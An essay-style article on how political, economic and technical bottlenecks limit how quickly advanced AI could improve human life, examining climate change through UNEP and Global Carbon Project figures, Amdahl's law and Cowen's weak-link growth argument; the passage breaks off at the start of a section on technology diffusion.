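# Political and Economic Bottlenecks, Technical Bottlenecks, and How Fast Advanced AI Could Improve Human Life

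## What holds progress back once AI is very capable

Artificial intelligence (AI) that matched human experts at most intellectual work could speed up science, medicine and engineering. How soon this would improve people's lives depends on bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the step or input that sets the pace of a whole process, so improving anything else changes little. Some writers argue that the bottleneck for problems such as climate change is politics and money. In their view, engineers already know what to build but governments and voters have not acted, so a more capable AI would help little. Others reply that AI could ease those obstacles, or avoid them by making the politically hard choice unnecessary.

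### Three kinds of bottleneck

A technical bottleneck comes from not knowing how to do something, or not being able to build it. Pharmacies sell remedies for cold symptoms but no cure for the cold, because nobody has found one. An economic bottleneck comes from cost, scarce inputs, or slow investment and reorganisation. A family may know how to repair its leaking roof but still have to wait, because it is short of money or every nearby roofer is booked until spring. A sociopolitical bottleneck comes from laws, institutions, interests, habits or disagreement. Suppose the owners of a block of flats have a builder's offer for a lift and can afford it. They still can't install it if the house rules require a unanimous vote and the ground-floor owners refuse to share the cost.

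Large problems usually mix all of these, as AI's demand for electricity shows. Fortune (2025) reported that companies including Microsoft and AMD urged US senators that year to speed up permits so that this demand would not strain the grid. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, had put his own money into Helion, a nuclear fusion start-up. The shortage of power is an economic bottleneck, the slow permits are a sociopolitical one, and fusion would remove a technical one. Whether a problem looks political or technical therefore depends partly on the route someone has in mind for solving it, and much of the dispute about AI is over whether an alternative route exists.

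The dispute concerns advanced AI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as human experts, runs in many copies and works faster than they do. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest description of such a system in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in every way a remote worker can. It can work on its own through tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct people and operate laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and they can work separately or together. Amodei later used the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is about AI's dangers. He sets aside whether and when anyone will build such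 a system, so a reader who doubts that it is near can still ask what would hold it back.

### From the technological fix to the bet on AI

People hoped that engineering might spare society its political quarrels long before modern AI. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). A technological fix reduces a social problem without first changing behaviour or institutions. Weinberg made the case for such fixes in a speech that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed as *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). He argued that social problems exist because many individuals act in ways that society finds unacceptable. Social engineering, his term for laws, education and moral appeals, has to persuade each of them to give up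 a near-term gain for a distant common one. He thought technological problems required far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple.

In each of his examples, a technological fix is supposed to work by reducing how many people must change their behaviour, or how often they must do it. An intrauterine device requires one decision, while the contraceptive pill requires one every day. A safer car protects drunk drivers even when campaigns have failed to reform them. A desalination plant would give Southern California more water without asking residents to use less or taking more from the north of the state.

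Weinberg conceded to his critics that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that each needs a political decision before it can start. Technology "will never replace social engineering", he wrote, but it gives the social engineer more options and more time. One of his own proposals shows the danger. In August 1965, police brutality set off six days of riots in Watts, a Black section of Los Angeles. Technology and Society recounts that Weinberg then wrote to a science adviser of President Johnson and suggested air conditioners for slum dwellers, since riots usually came in hot weather. Air conditioners could lower the temperature, but they would do nothing about police brutality.

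In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked a different hope, the "singularity", in which a machine smarter than people designs still smarter ones until they have quickly solved every technical problem. In one version he quoted, an AI solves protein design in a few hours, orders the proteins from laboratories by email and has working nanotechnology two days later. Kelly used "thinkism" to describe the underlying belief that a mind can solve problems merely by thinking about them hard enough. He answered that experiments on living things take calendar time because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than nature, he argued, but researchers must first check them against the real process,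 which they can't speed up.

Kelly accepted that AI would accelerate discovery, perhaps significantly, but he objected to the word "instant". His essay hardly mentions politics. The bottlenecks he describes are technical ones that thought alone cannot remove, so anyone who believes that politics holds back action on climate change needs a different argument from Kelly's.

In *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, Altman listed "fixing the climate" with a space colony and the discovery of all of physics as triumphs he expected to come incrementally (quoted in Fortune, 2024). In the next sentence, which the commentator M.G. Siegler also reproduced, he based this promise on nearly limitless intelligence and abundant energy. By June 2025 he had added a condition. He wrote that intelligence and energy had long been the fundamental limiters on human progress, and that with plenty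 of both "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else (excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). People who regard climate change as a political problem would put much more emphasis on governance than Altman did.

Three days after *The Intelligence Age* appeared, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, held a summit on AI and energy, whose conclusions are in its *Memo to the President on AI & Energy* (2024). An interviewer there asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet its climate goals while also meeting AI's energy demand. According to ITPro's report, *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, he replied that the world would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. Schmidt thus accepted the sceptics'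 view of politics but drew the opposite conclusion. His bet pays off only if AI delivers something that requires less political organisation than the climate goals did. In the remarks ITPro printed, he mentioned only possible gains such as better battery materials and smaller losses in power lines.

In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and had conflated the general language models that consume most of the power with specialised systems that might help with the climate. He also thought that a few billionaires should not make such a bet on everyone's behalf. That objection applies however capable AI becomes, but his doubts about language models concerned the ones he knew, which reasoned far less well than the dispute over advanced AI assumes.

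### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's essay, published the following month, offers a way to compare tasks. He begins by rejecting two extremes. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He answers, much as Kelly did, that building hardware and running biological experiments takes time. The second is that data or social factors already limit progress so completely that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. He takes this worry seriously and credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising it, though he doubts that they fully hold it. His answer is mostly a judgement from experience. He says he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse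 it.

To find the middle ground, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little once it has run out of planes. He similarly considers the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence when everything else stays the same. He guesses at five factors that limit those returns and suggests how intelligence might weaken some of them in the long run.

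| Limiting factor | Why more intelligence may not help | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace, and many experiments must follow one another | Laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
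| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system small errors compound, so even a huge gain in computing extends a forecast only slightly | In biology, tools that measure or alter one part of a system precisely |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments slow or block things that work technically, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight | Better clinical trial systems, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
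| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy | Nothing |

The list leans towards technical bottlenecks. Money has no separate entry, although Amodei takes his vocabulary from economics and discusses poverty and growth at length elsewhere in the essay. All the sociopolitical bottlenecks fall under "constraints from humans", which covers two very different things. Some constraints are rules that people have good reason to keep, such as those against harming patients, and Amodei says that an AI with sound values would not want to break them. He regards others as plain inefficiency. An AI that "got around" human constraints could therefore be welcome or alarming, depending on the kind of constraint.

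Amodei's central claim is that other factors limit intelligence heavily at first, and that intelligence later finds more and more ways around them, though they never disappear entirely. This is easier to picture for laboratory methods, where a research group can adopt a better technique by itself, than for politics. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a reply from January 2025, applies Amodei's question about marginal returns to American healthcare and defence procurement. The reply points out that people have offered creative ideas for reforming both for decades. Political will is what is scarce, and it is not obvious that intelligence supplies it. Amodei's own examples face the same difficulty, because somebody has to pass the law that changes the trial system or agree to host the new jurisdiction. He also admits that he is less confident that AI will produce economic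 growth or reduce inequality than that it will invent fundamental technologies.

### Time per project and projects per year

A formula from computing shows how much one slow stage can matter. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it becomes faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI accelerates, and k is the factor by which AI accelerates it. Suppose a ten-year project consists of three years of research and seven years of testing, approval and construction. If AI does the research ten times faster, p is 0.3 and k is 10. The research then takes 0.3 years and the rest still takes seven, so the project takes 7.3 years, a speed-up of about 1.37 times.

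| How much faster AI makes its part | Ten-year project, AI speeds up 3 years | Ten-year project, AI speeds up 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 times | 7.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 times | 7.03 years | 1.09 years |
| Without limit | 7 years | 1 year |

Past a certain point, making AI faster hardly shortens a project, and the time saved depends almost entirely on how much of the work AI can speed up. AI can't make a whole project ten times faster unless it speeds up work that took at least nine tenths of the original time. Reforming the slow stages can also save more time than any further speed-up of the fast one. If a project needs three years of research and seven years of testing, approval and construction, instantaneous research would cut the total to seven years, while a government that halved the later stages would cut it to 6.5. Economists use a related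 idea in weak-link models of growth, in which one necessary task limits total output however well the others go.

The law treats p as fixed, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is. AI might take over some of the approval paperwork, or produce designs that fail less often and so need fewer rounds of testing. In these terms, Amodei's claim that the limits loosen over time means that p will grow. A sceptic about politics replies that legislatures, courts and neighbours account for the remaining years, and that p will stay roughly where it is.

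Amdahl's law also describes a single project, but a society runs many at once. Suppose a research team hands over one project every three years. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the team hands over ten in that time, though each still takes 7.3 years from start to finish. For about seven years, the number of projects finished each year would change little, because those projects had left the research stage before the AI arrived. After that, ten times as many would finish each year, even though the time per project had fallen by only about a quarter.

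That result requires enough room in the later stages. The number of projects in a stage equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the time they stay. Before AI, the seven-year stage held a little over two of this team's projects; afterwards it would have to hold about 23. If there are test sites, inspectors and builders for only five, the team finishes about twice as many projects per year as before, and the rest wait in a queue. Once the queue is long enough, a new project takes more than the original ten years. The team could avoid this by using AI to pick the most promising projects and dropping the others, but then the gain would be mostly in the quality of projects, not their number.

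Dependence between projects also limits progress, because a discovery that needs the result of another must wait for it. Amodei accepts that experiments take some minimum time and that researchers must repeat them a certain number of times. However, he believes that many and perhaps most of the major discoveries in biology are independent, so researchers could work on them massively in parallel despite the delay. His forecast of very fast medical progress depends on this. Parallel work helps less when people need one particular project finished. A town waiting for a single power line won't get it sooner if nine other proposals reach the planning office in the same year, and it may wait longer.

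## The case that climate change is blocked by politics, not by missing knowledge

Climate change is a common example of a problem that more intelligence would not solve. Most of the warming comes from carbon dioxide (CO2), which people release by burning coal, oil and gas, and factories already make equipment that runs without those fuels. The sceptical argument about AI goes roughly like this:

1. Existing technology would be enough, or nearly enough, to stop the warming.
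2. Politics and money keep people from using it.
3. AI mainly supplies knowledge, which is not what is missing.
4. Even a very capable AI would therefore add little.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If an important technology is missing, AI could help to invent it. If AI can do more than supply knowledge, it might address the political or financial obstacles directly. The premise about politics and money also combines two bottlenecks that invention affects differently. A cheaper wind turbine helps a buyer who is short of money, but it does little for one whose government refuses planning permission.

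### Who makes the argument

The week after Altman listed "fixing the climate" among AI's coming triumphs, the journalist James Temple (2024) replied in MIT Technology Review that nobody was in a position to promise this. He thought Altman had misunderstood what kind of problem climate change is. In a passage that Become Climate Activist's *AI and climate change* reprints, Temple argued that the power sector already has all the technology it needs in nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries. Fossil fuels nevertheless generated 60% of US electricity, which he called a regulatory failure as much as a technological one. For industry in general, he wanted increasingly aggressive policies that would pay or force everyone to replace their machinery, but he did not claim that all the technology needed there already exists.

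In *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, Samuel Dotson (2026) writes that the world already has the technology to solve the whole problem. Dotson models energy systems for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group. He blames the delay on fossil-fuel interests and a lack of political will. He thinks governments have plenty of technical analyses, and that changing policy requires building coalitions, winning public support and overcoming the firms that profit from the present system. In his view, AI does not help with any of these.

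Dotson adds that an AI planning the energy transition would have to make trade-offs between cost, reliability, fairness and emissions. People weigh these differently because they disagree about what is just, so no calculation can settle the trade-offs for them. He also worries that officials would use a language model's apparent authority as an excuse to dismiss the public's concerns.

Dotson cites the Manhattan Project, the Apollo Moon landings and the international cooperation that is healing the ozone layer as examples of what commitment can achieve. Weinberg drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, because so few people had to agree to it. Ozone is Dotson's best example, because many countries had to cooperate. In the other two, one government paid for one product, and households did not have to make changes such as replacing their boilers.

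These writers mostly have today's AI in mind, which leaves open whether a better system would change their conclusion. A commentary published by Project Syndicate before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 grants, for the sake of argument, that artificial general intelligence might arrive within five years and produce stable nuclear fusion or more efficient solar cells. It argues that people would still have to build and pay for the new plants amid the same conflicting political, financial and social interests that slow today's projects. The commentary claims only that "many" of the necessary technologies exist, and it accepts that they could be cheaper or more efficient. This position is easier to defend than Dotson's, and it leaves AI more to do, because a technology's price affects how many people have an interest in adopting it.

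Some campaigners allow no such exceptions. *AI climate hopium is going to burn the planet*, from the newsletter reddmonitor, calls climate change a political problem, not a technological one. People outside the AI debate often describe it similarly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the shortfall in emission cuts "a leadership gap", according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). Mohamed Adow, who directs the think tank Power Shift Africa, told reporters that "the technology is racing ahead while political leadership is dragging its feet", as quoted in the National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

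Housing shortages are a second example. Builders have long known how to build blocks of flats, but in many expensive cities planning rules limit how many they may build, and existing residents often defend those rules. Suppose a flat sells for 500,000 and costs 300,000 to build, so permission to build one is worth 200,000. If AI cut the building cost to 200,000 while the council allowed the same number of flats, buyers would still pay 500,000. The permission would be worth 300,000, and the landowner would gain the whole saving. Cheaper construction would bring more homes only where cost, rather than permission, limits building. Wind farms face a similar problem wherever planners cap the number of turbines.

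### Where emissions and promises stand

The Global Carbon Project is an international group of scientists that adds up the world's emissions every year. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuels and cement will release 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 this year, 0.4% less than in 2025. Deforestation, peat fires and other land-use changes bring the projected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion.

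The small fall in fossil emissions forecast for 2026 is uncertain and may not last. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), an analysis by the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Pierre Friedlingstein, forecasts a change between a 1.5% fall and a 0.6% rise. Oil accounts for most of the decline, because the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up energy prices. Friedlingstein attributed about half of the fall to the war and would not rule out a rebound in 2027, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026).

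The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares emissions with what governments have promised. It counts all greenhouse gases, converting the others into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming, so its totals are higher than counts of CO2 alone. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes and concludes that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. UNEP now measures countries against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and then has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

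| Cut in emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path that returns to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% | 69% |
| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| Governments' new pledges, if they fully keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% | not given |

In 2035 the pledges would leave emissions 16 billion tonnes a year above the path that returns to 1.5°C. Against the path that UNEP used the year before, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The gap is smaller because UNEP changed the path, not because countries cut emissions. The old path assumed cuts starting in 2020, which did not happen, while the new one starts in 2025 and allows warming to go higher.

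The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges and continue with similar efforts. If they also met their net-zero targets for later decades, warming would reach about 2.1°C. Failure to keep pledges for the next ten years therefore accounts for only 0.2°C of the gap between current policies and the 1.5°C target. Much more of the gap comes from emissions cuts that governments have not promised for those years, or have promised only for later decades, when other leaders will be in office.

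### How much of the delay is political

UNEP's warming projection recently worsened, largely because of a political decision. A year earlier, UNEP had expected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if governments kept their pledges, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), the report's co-author Anne Olhoff attributed the worse outlook to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. The withdrawal also made the gap between pledges and policies look smaller, because UNEP replaced the American pledge with a projection of American policy. The Mail & Guardian notes that, without that substitution, governments had made little overall progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

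Countries with access to much the same technology have also had very different results. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, counts 40 economies that significantly cut their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while growing, up from 22 in the decade before. They produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. India's fossil emissions will rise by 4.4% this year, which We Demain links to economic growth, construction and a growing need for cooling, which the country still meets largely with coal. A government with many citizens who have never had air conditioning faces a different choice from one replacing old power stations. Part of India's obstacle is therefore economic, and more determined leaders would not remove that part.

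Evidence on policies partly supports the sceptics. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations and found that electricity-sector policies had cut emissions by an average of 9%, compared with what would have happened without them. Carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes were associated with reductions of 5% to 13%. Governments can therefore lower emissions with tools they already have, but the typical effect is far below the 45% cut that UNEP's path requires by 2035. These averages come from policies that governments were willing to pass, many of them mild, so they can't show how much a much stricter policy would achieve or whether voters would keep it.

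A carbon tax works by making fossil fuels more expensive, and this year's closure of the Strait of Hormuz did the same abruptly. CSIRO reports no drop in India's road-transport emissions and no direct effect on Japan's, because both countries fix the price of road fuel. Some European countries also acted to hold prices down. These governments chose to shield drivers from the kind of price signal that economists recommend for the climate. They had reasons to, since a sudden rise in fuel prices hurts people who can't quickly change how they travel, but this was a political choice that a better engine or battery design would not have settled.

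Clean technology is also spreading too slowly to cut emissions at the rate UNEP's path requires by itself. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more CO2 this year than last, offsetting two thirds of the roughly 0.75 billion tonnes that rising demand would otherwise add. UNEP's path requires emissions to fall by an average of 5.7% a year until 2035. At that rate, fossil CO2 would drop by about 2.2 billion tonnes in the first year. To achieve this and offset rising demand, clean technology would have to avoid nearly 3 billion extra tonnes, about six times as much as it does now. Fossil emissions also fell by 5.7% in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, but rose again afterwards.

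Lower demand could reduce the number of solar panels needed, so production doesn't have to grow exactly sixfold. But "only deployment" is still a misleading phrase, because deployment on this scale requires factories, power lines, trained electricians and loans. Even if a government overcame all political resistance tomorrow, it would have to wait for them.

### Whether the technology is in hand

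People who disagree about whether the world has the necessary technology often mean different things by "has". They may mean that engineers have made the technology work at least once, that a customer can order it, or that it costs no more than what it would replace. Solar power meets all three standards in many places. A plant that makes steel with clean hydrogen may meet only the first. Dotson's claim is close to true if a working example is enough, but much weaker if the technology also has to compete on price.

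Electricity is the sceptics' strongest example. UNEP's path requires renewable capacity to at least triple from its 2025 level by 2035, and coal-fired generation to fall by at least 75%. Builders can already order the solar panels, turbines and batteries for this. Renewable capacity has grown three times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected, and solar capacity seven times faster. Yet coal, oil and gas use has kept growing, although more slowly than before.

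Protecting forests requires even less new technology. The Global Carbon Project estimates that permanent deforestation released about 3.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year between 2016 and 2025, while new and regrown forests absorbed about half that amount. People start almost all peat fires. Satellites and AI can help find illegal clearing sooner, but it is already technically easy to stop cutting down forests. Protection depends on whether landowners earn more from standing forest and whether the police enforce the law.

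Emissions from heavy industry and aviation are harder to cut. Cement makers heat limestone, which itself gives off CO2, so a clean fuel removes only part of the emissions. They would have to capture the rest or use a different material. Most steelmakers use coal to strip oxygen from iron ore as well as to provide heat. Hydrogen can do the same job, but clean hydrogen is expensive. Batteries are too heavy for long flights, and low-carbon jet fuel is scarce and much more expensive than kerosene. In each case engineers know at least one method that works, but they do not yet know how to make it cheap and use it everywhere, so the bottleneck is both technical and economic.

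The largest gap is in carbon removal, taking CO2 out of the air and storing it permanently. UNEP's path to bring warming back to 1.5°C requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes this century, about eight years of the world's current CO2 emissions. According to the Global Carbon Project, new removal methods, which exclude planting forests, now offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, or at most about 2.2 million tonnes. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the 320 billion tonnes would come to around 4.3 billion a year, some two thousand times as much. Forests could supply part of this, but the world currently loses more forest than it plants.

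UNEP describes removal on that scale as uncertain, for both technological and socioeconomic reasons. Much of the need for it arose because governments failed to cut emissions in time to avoid warming that now has to be reversed. The claim that existing technology is enough was therefore truer when governments could still have kept warming below 1.5°C, and it becomes less true with every year they delay. It is fair to say that politics caused the problem, but it doesn't follow that politics alone can now solve it.

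| Part of the problem | Can people buy a clean alternative today? | What mainly limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, and often at a competitive price | Permits, power lines, finance, and owners of existing plants |
| Cars | Yes | Price, charging points and the slow replacement of old cars |
| Forests and peatlands | None needed | Income from clearing land, and weak enforcement |
| Steel and cement | Only in small amounts | Cost, and processes that few firms have tried at full scale |
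| Long flights | Only in small amounts | Cost and scarcity of clean fuel |
| Carbon removal | Hardly any, apart from forests | Immature methods, high cost, and few buyers unless governments pay |

### What AI could add, and what it emits

Even Dotson accepts that AI can help the climate by improving weather forecasts, showing how climate change will affect a particular region, helping chemists find useful molecules and speeding up engineering work on clean-energy projects. Like Marcus, he distinguishes these specialised systems from the general chatbots that drive most data-centre construction. He thinks the specialised uses are valuable but do not address the lack of political will.

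Data centres emit less than the debate about them might suggest. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), which summarises work by John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk, reports that AI and data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and produced roughly 0.5% of its energy-related CO2 emissions. That is about 0.2 billion tonnes a year on the figures above. In En-ROADS, a climate simulator developed by MIT Sloan and Climate Interactive, AI's own emissions add perhaps 0.1°C of warming by 2100.

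However, data centres' demand for electricity is rising fast. reddmonitor cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) report, *Energy and AI*, which projects that they could use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the recent level and slightly more than Japan uses. The increase is steeper relative to the grid in the United States. Dotson cites a high projection from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory of 600 terawatt-hours by 2028, nearly 13% of national demand.

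How much the extra electricity adds to emissions depends on policy. In UCS modelling, gas plants would supply most of it under current US policies, but solar and wind would supply most of it under stronger clean-energy policies. Company accounts can hide the added emissions. Sterman and Turliuk describe a technology firm that claimed carbon-free power for a new data centre because it had bought the output of an existing nuclear plant. The plant produced no more electricity than before, so other customers had to draw more from a grid that relies heavily on coal and gas.

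The IEA is optimistic that AI could eventually cut the energy sector's emissions by more than data centres add, according to reddmonitor. A small cut would be enough. The saving from an AI tool is the share of emissions it could affect, times the percentage it cuts where it is used, times the share of potential users who adopt it. Suppose AI control systems for buildings and factories could affect 40% of energy emissions and cut them by 10% where installed. Full adoption would save 4% of energy emissions, or about 1.5 billion tonnes a year. If a quarter of owners adopted them, the saving would be 1%, still about twice what data centres emit.

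Both results are far below the 16 billion tonnes by which the pledges fall short in 2035. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how much such estimates depend on adoption. Adoption depends on whether owners can afford the system, whether they are required to install it and whether the person who pays for it gets the savings. Economic and sociopolitical bottlenecks therefore affect AI's contribution as well as existing technologies.

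People can also use AI for the opposite purpose. In a later article quoted by reddmonitor, Temple argued that without suitable policies, the oil and gas industry was more likely to use AI to find new deposits than to locate methane leaks. If AI lowers the cost of both tasks, companies will mostly use it for the one in greater demand.

Sterman thinks economic growth is a bigger danger than data centres' electricity use. If AI makes the economy more productive, people will have more to spend, and much of what they buy will cause emissions. His example is a household that saves thousands a year with an electric car and spends the money on a trip to Disney World, which may cause more emissions than the car avoided. In En-ROADS, an AI that eventually raised world output by 25% would increase expected warming in 2100 from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. Both figures are above UNEP's 2.8°C, so the difference between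 them is more informative than either one.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI would add little. An AI that raised world output by a quarter would be a very powerful technology, and the calculation assumes that it would increase growth without cutting emissions by a comparable amount. That could happen, because growth from AI would spread through ordinary markets, while cleaner production often needs a policy to make it profitable. But a richer society could also afford more solar panels and more carbon removal, and in the same simulator warming stays below 2°C when the user adds a meaningful carbon price and other strong policies. The strongest form of the sceptics' case is that the same AI could make the climate better or worse, and that governments would largely decide which.

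### The cost of waiting for AI

Even a useful invention might come late. MIT Sloan stresses that AI raises emissions now, while any reductions it makes possible must wait for researchers to move from the laboratory to a pilot plant, raise capital and build worldwide. Dotson compares two paths to zero emissions for the United States. If the country delays action in the hope of a breakthrough, it emits more than four times as much CO2 in total as on the other path. He calls the scenarios stylised, and the multiple depends on how long the delay lasts and how steep the later cuts are.

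The world's remaining carbon budget gives a simpler way to see the effect. This is the total amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes a given level. CSIRO puts it at 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 510 billion for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. Suppose emissions stay at 43.3 billion tonnes a year until cuts begin and then fall in a straight line to zero. The number of years available for the decline is:

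years for the decline = 2 × (B/E − d)

B is the remaining budget, E is yearly emissions and d is the number of years before cuts begin. The 2 is there because emissions that fall in a straight line to zero add up to half of what they would if they stayed at the starting level for the same number of years.

| Warming limit | Cuts begin now | Cuts begin in 5 years | Cuts begin in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
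| 1.5°C | 7 years | Too late | Too late |
| 1.7°C | 24 years | 14 years | 4 years |
| 2°C | 48 years | 38 years | 28 years |

Each year of delay takes two years off the time left to replace the world's power stations, vehicles and factories. An AI that arrived in ten years would have to make the transition far faster just to make up for the delay. It would have only four years to meet the 1.7°C limit, and no likely invention could do that without large-scale carbon removal.

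This is an argument against waiting for AI, as Schmidt's bet might tempt governments to do, but not against AI itself, since a country can build wind farms and fund research in the same year. Temple's later article compared the promise that AI will cut emissions in the future to carbon offsets, where a company keeps polluting and pays for trees that are supposed to absorb the same amount later. He also pointed out that nothing holds the technology companies to account if their emissions rise and the solution never comes.

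### How much of the argument survives

The argument is strongest for electricity, cars and forests over the next ten years. The equipment needed for clean electricity and cars is already on sale, and protecting forests requires no new equipment. Better solar cells would help a little, but most of the possible gain would come from installing today's cells sooner. Money remains a serious obstacle in poorer countries, so cowardly politicians and oil companies are not to blame for the whole delay.

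The case that politics is the main obstacle is weaker for steel, cement and long flights, and it fails for carbon removal, where no method is both cheap and ready at the necessary scale. AI could plausibly help find better materials and processes in these areas. They matter most for later emissions cuts and for bringing temperatures back down, so inventions would have more time to spread. Somebody would still have to pay companies to remove CO2 from the air, because the benefit is spread across everyone on Earth and the company itself gets very little of it.

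The premise that AI mainly supplies knowledge is accurate enough for the systems Dotson describes, which summarise research and write code. It still needs defending for advanced AI, which could also prepare a wind farm's permit application, plan its grid connection, negotiate with its neighbours and look for cheaper finance. In sectors where the technology already exists, AI's value would depend almost entirely on whether this work gets turbines built sooner, or whether officials, investors and neighbours still take as long as before.

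## The case that economic weak links slow even very capable AI

Economists extend this argument to whole economies. If AI transformed office work but left nurses, electricians and lorry drivers working as before, those jobs would increasingly limit economic growth. This applies even in a country with quick permits and cooperative neighbours, because nobody has to block anything for growth to slow.

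### Cowen's half a percentage point

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year, though he calls this very much a guess in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He says he is about as optimistic about the technology as the people who work on it, and that his estimate instead reflects doubts about everything around it.

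Under cost disease, sectors that improve slowly take a growing share of spending. A string quartet needs four players today, as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere or they will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. In the interview *Tyler Cowen*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI would not bring growth of 20% a year. Cowen pointed to government, healthcare, education and non-profit organisations, which by his own rough numbers make up half of the US economy. He thought that organisations in these sectors that fail to use AI would survive for perhaps 30 years before others replaced them.

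Suppose half of all spending goes to a fast sector that grows by 10% a year and half to a slow one that grows by 1%. The economy then grows by 5.5%. If falling prices later shrink the fast sector's share to a quarter, growth drops to 3.25%, although neither sector has slowed down.

Cowen also expects human steps to matter more as AI gets better. If drug companies had ten times as many good ideas, the speed of approval would limit the supply of new medicines. Employees who dislike AI can have a similar effect, and so can energy shortages. In some teams, the weakest member determines the result. A basketball team, for instance, can keep attacking its opponent's worst defender. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Cowen argues that in a team of people and AIs, the weakest member will soon be a person, so improving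 the AI further will add little.

Patel objected that cost disease assumes a limited supply of workers, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that when one input becomes abundant, the scarce ones limit output more, and that cost disease is one case of this general rule. For example, he said, much of sub-Saharan Africa has no reliable supply of clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce.

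Some of his other evidence is weaker. He notes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, and infers that extra intelligence would not raise output dramatically. But workers differ little in intelligence compared with how far the AI in question would exceed them, and a useful discovery benefits millions of people who never pay the discoverer. He also pointed out in early 2025 that market prices did not imply a rapid transformation, but those prices reflected investors' expectations at the time, which can change.

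An extra half a percentage point of annual growth, 2.5% instead of 2%, would make an economy about 16% richer after 30 years, though few people would notice the difference in any single year. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the description of a keynote in which Cowen again expected human bottlenecks to hold growth to about 2.5%.

### Invention, products and diffusion

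Cowen relies partly on the history of diffusion, the spread of a technology after its invention. By his account, electricity took up to forty years to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a theory around diffusion. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and diffusion as separate stages because each has its own speed limit.

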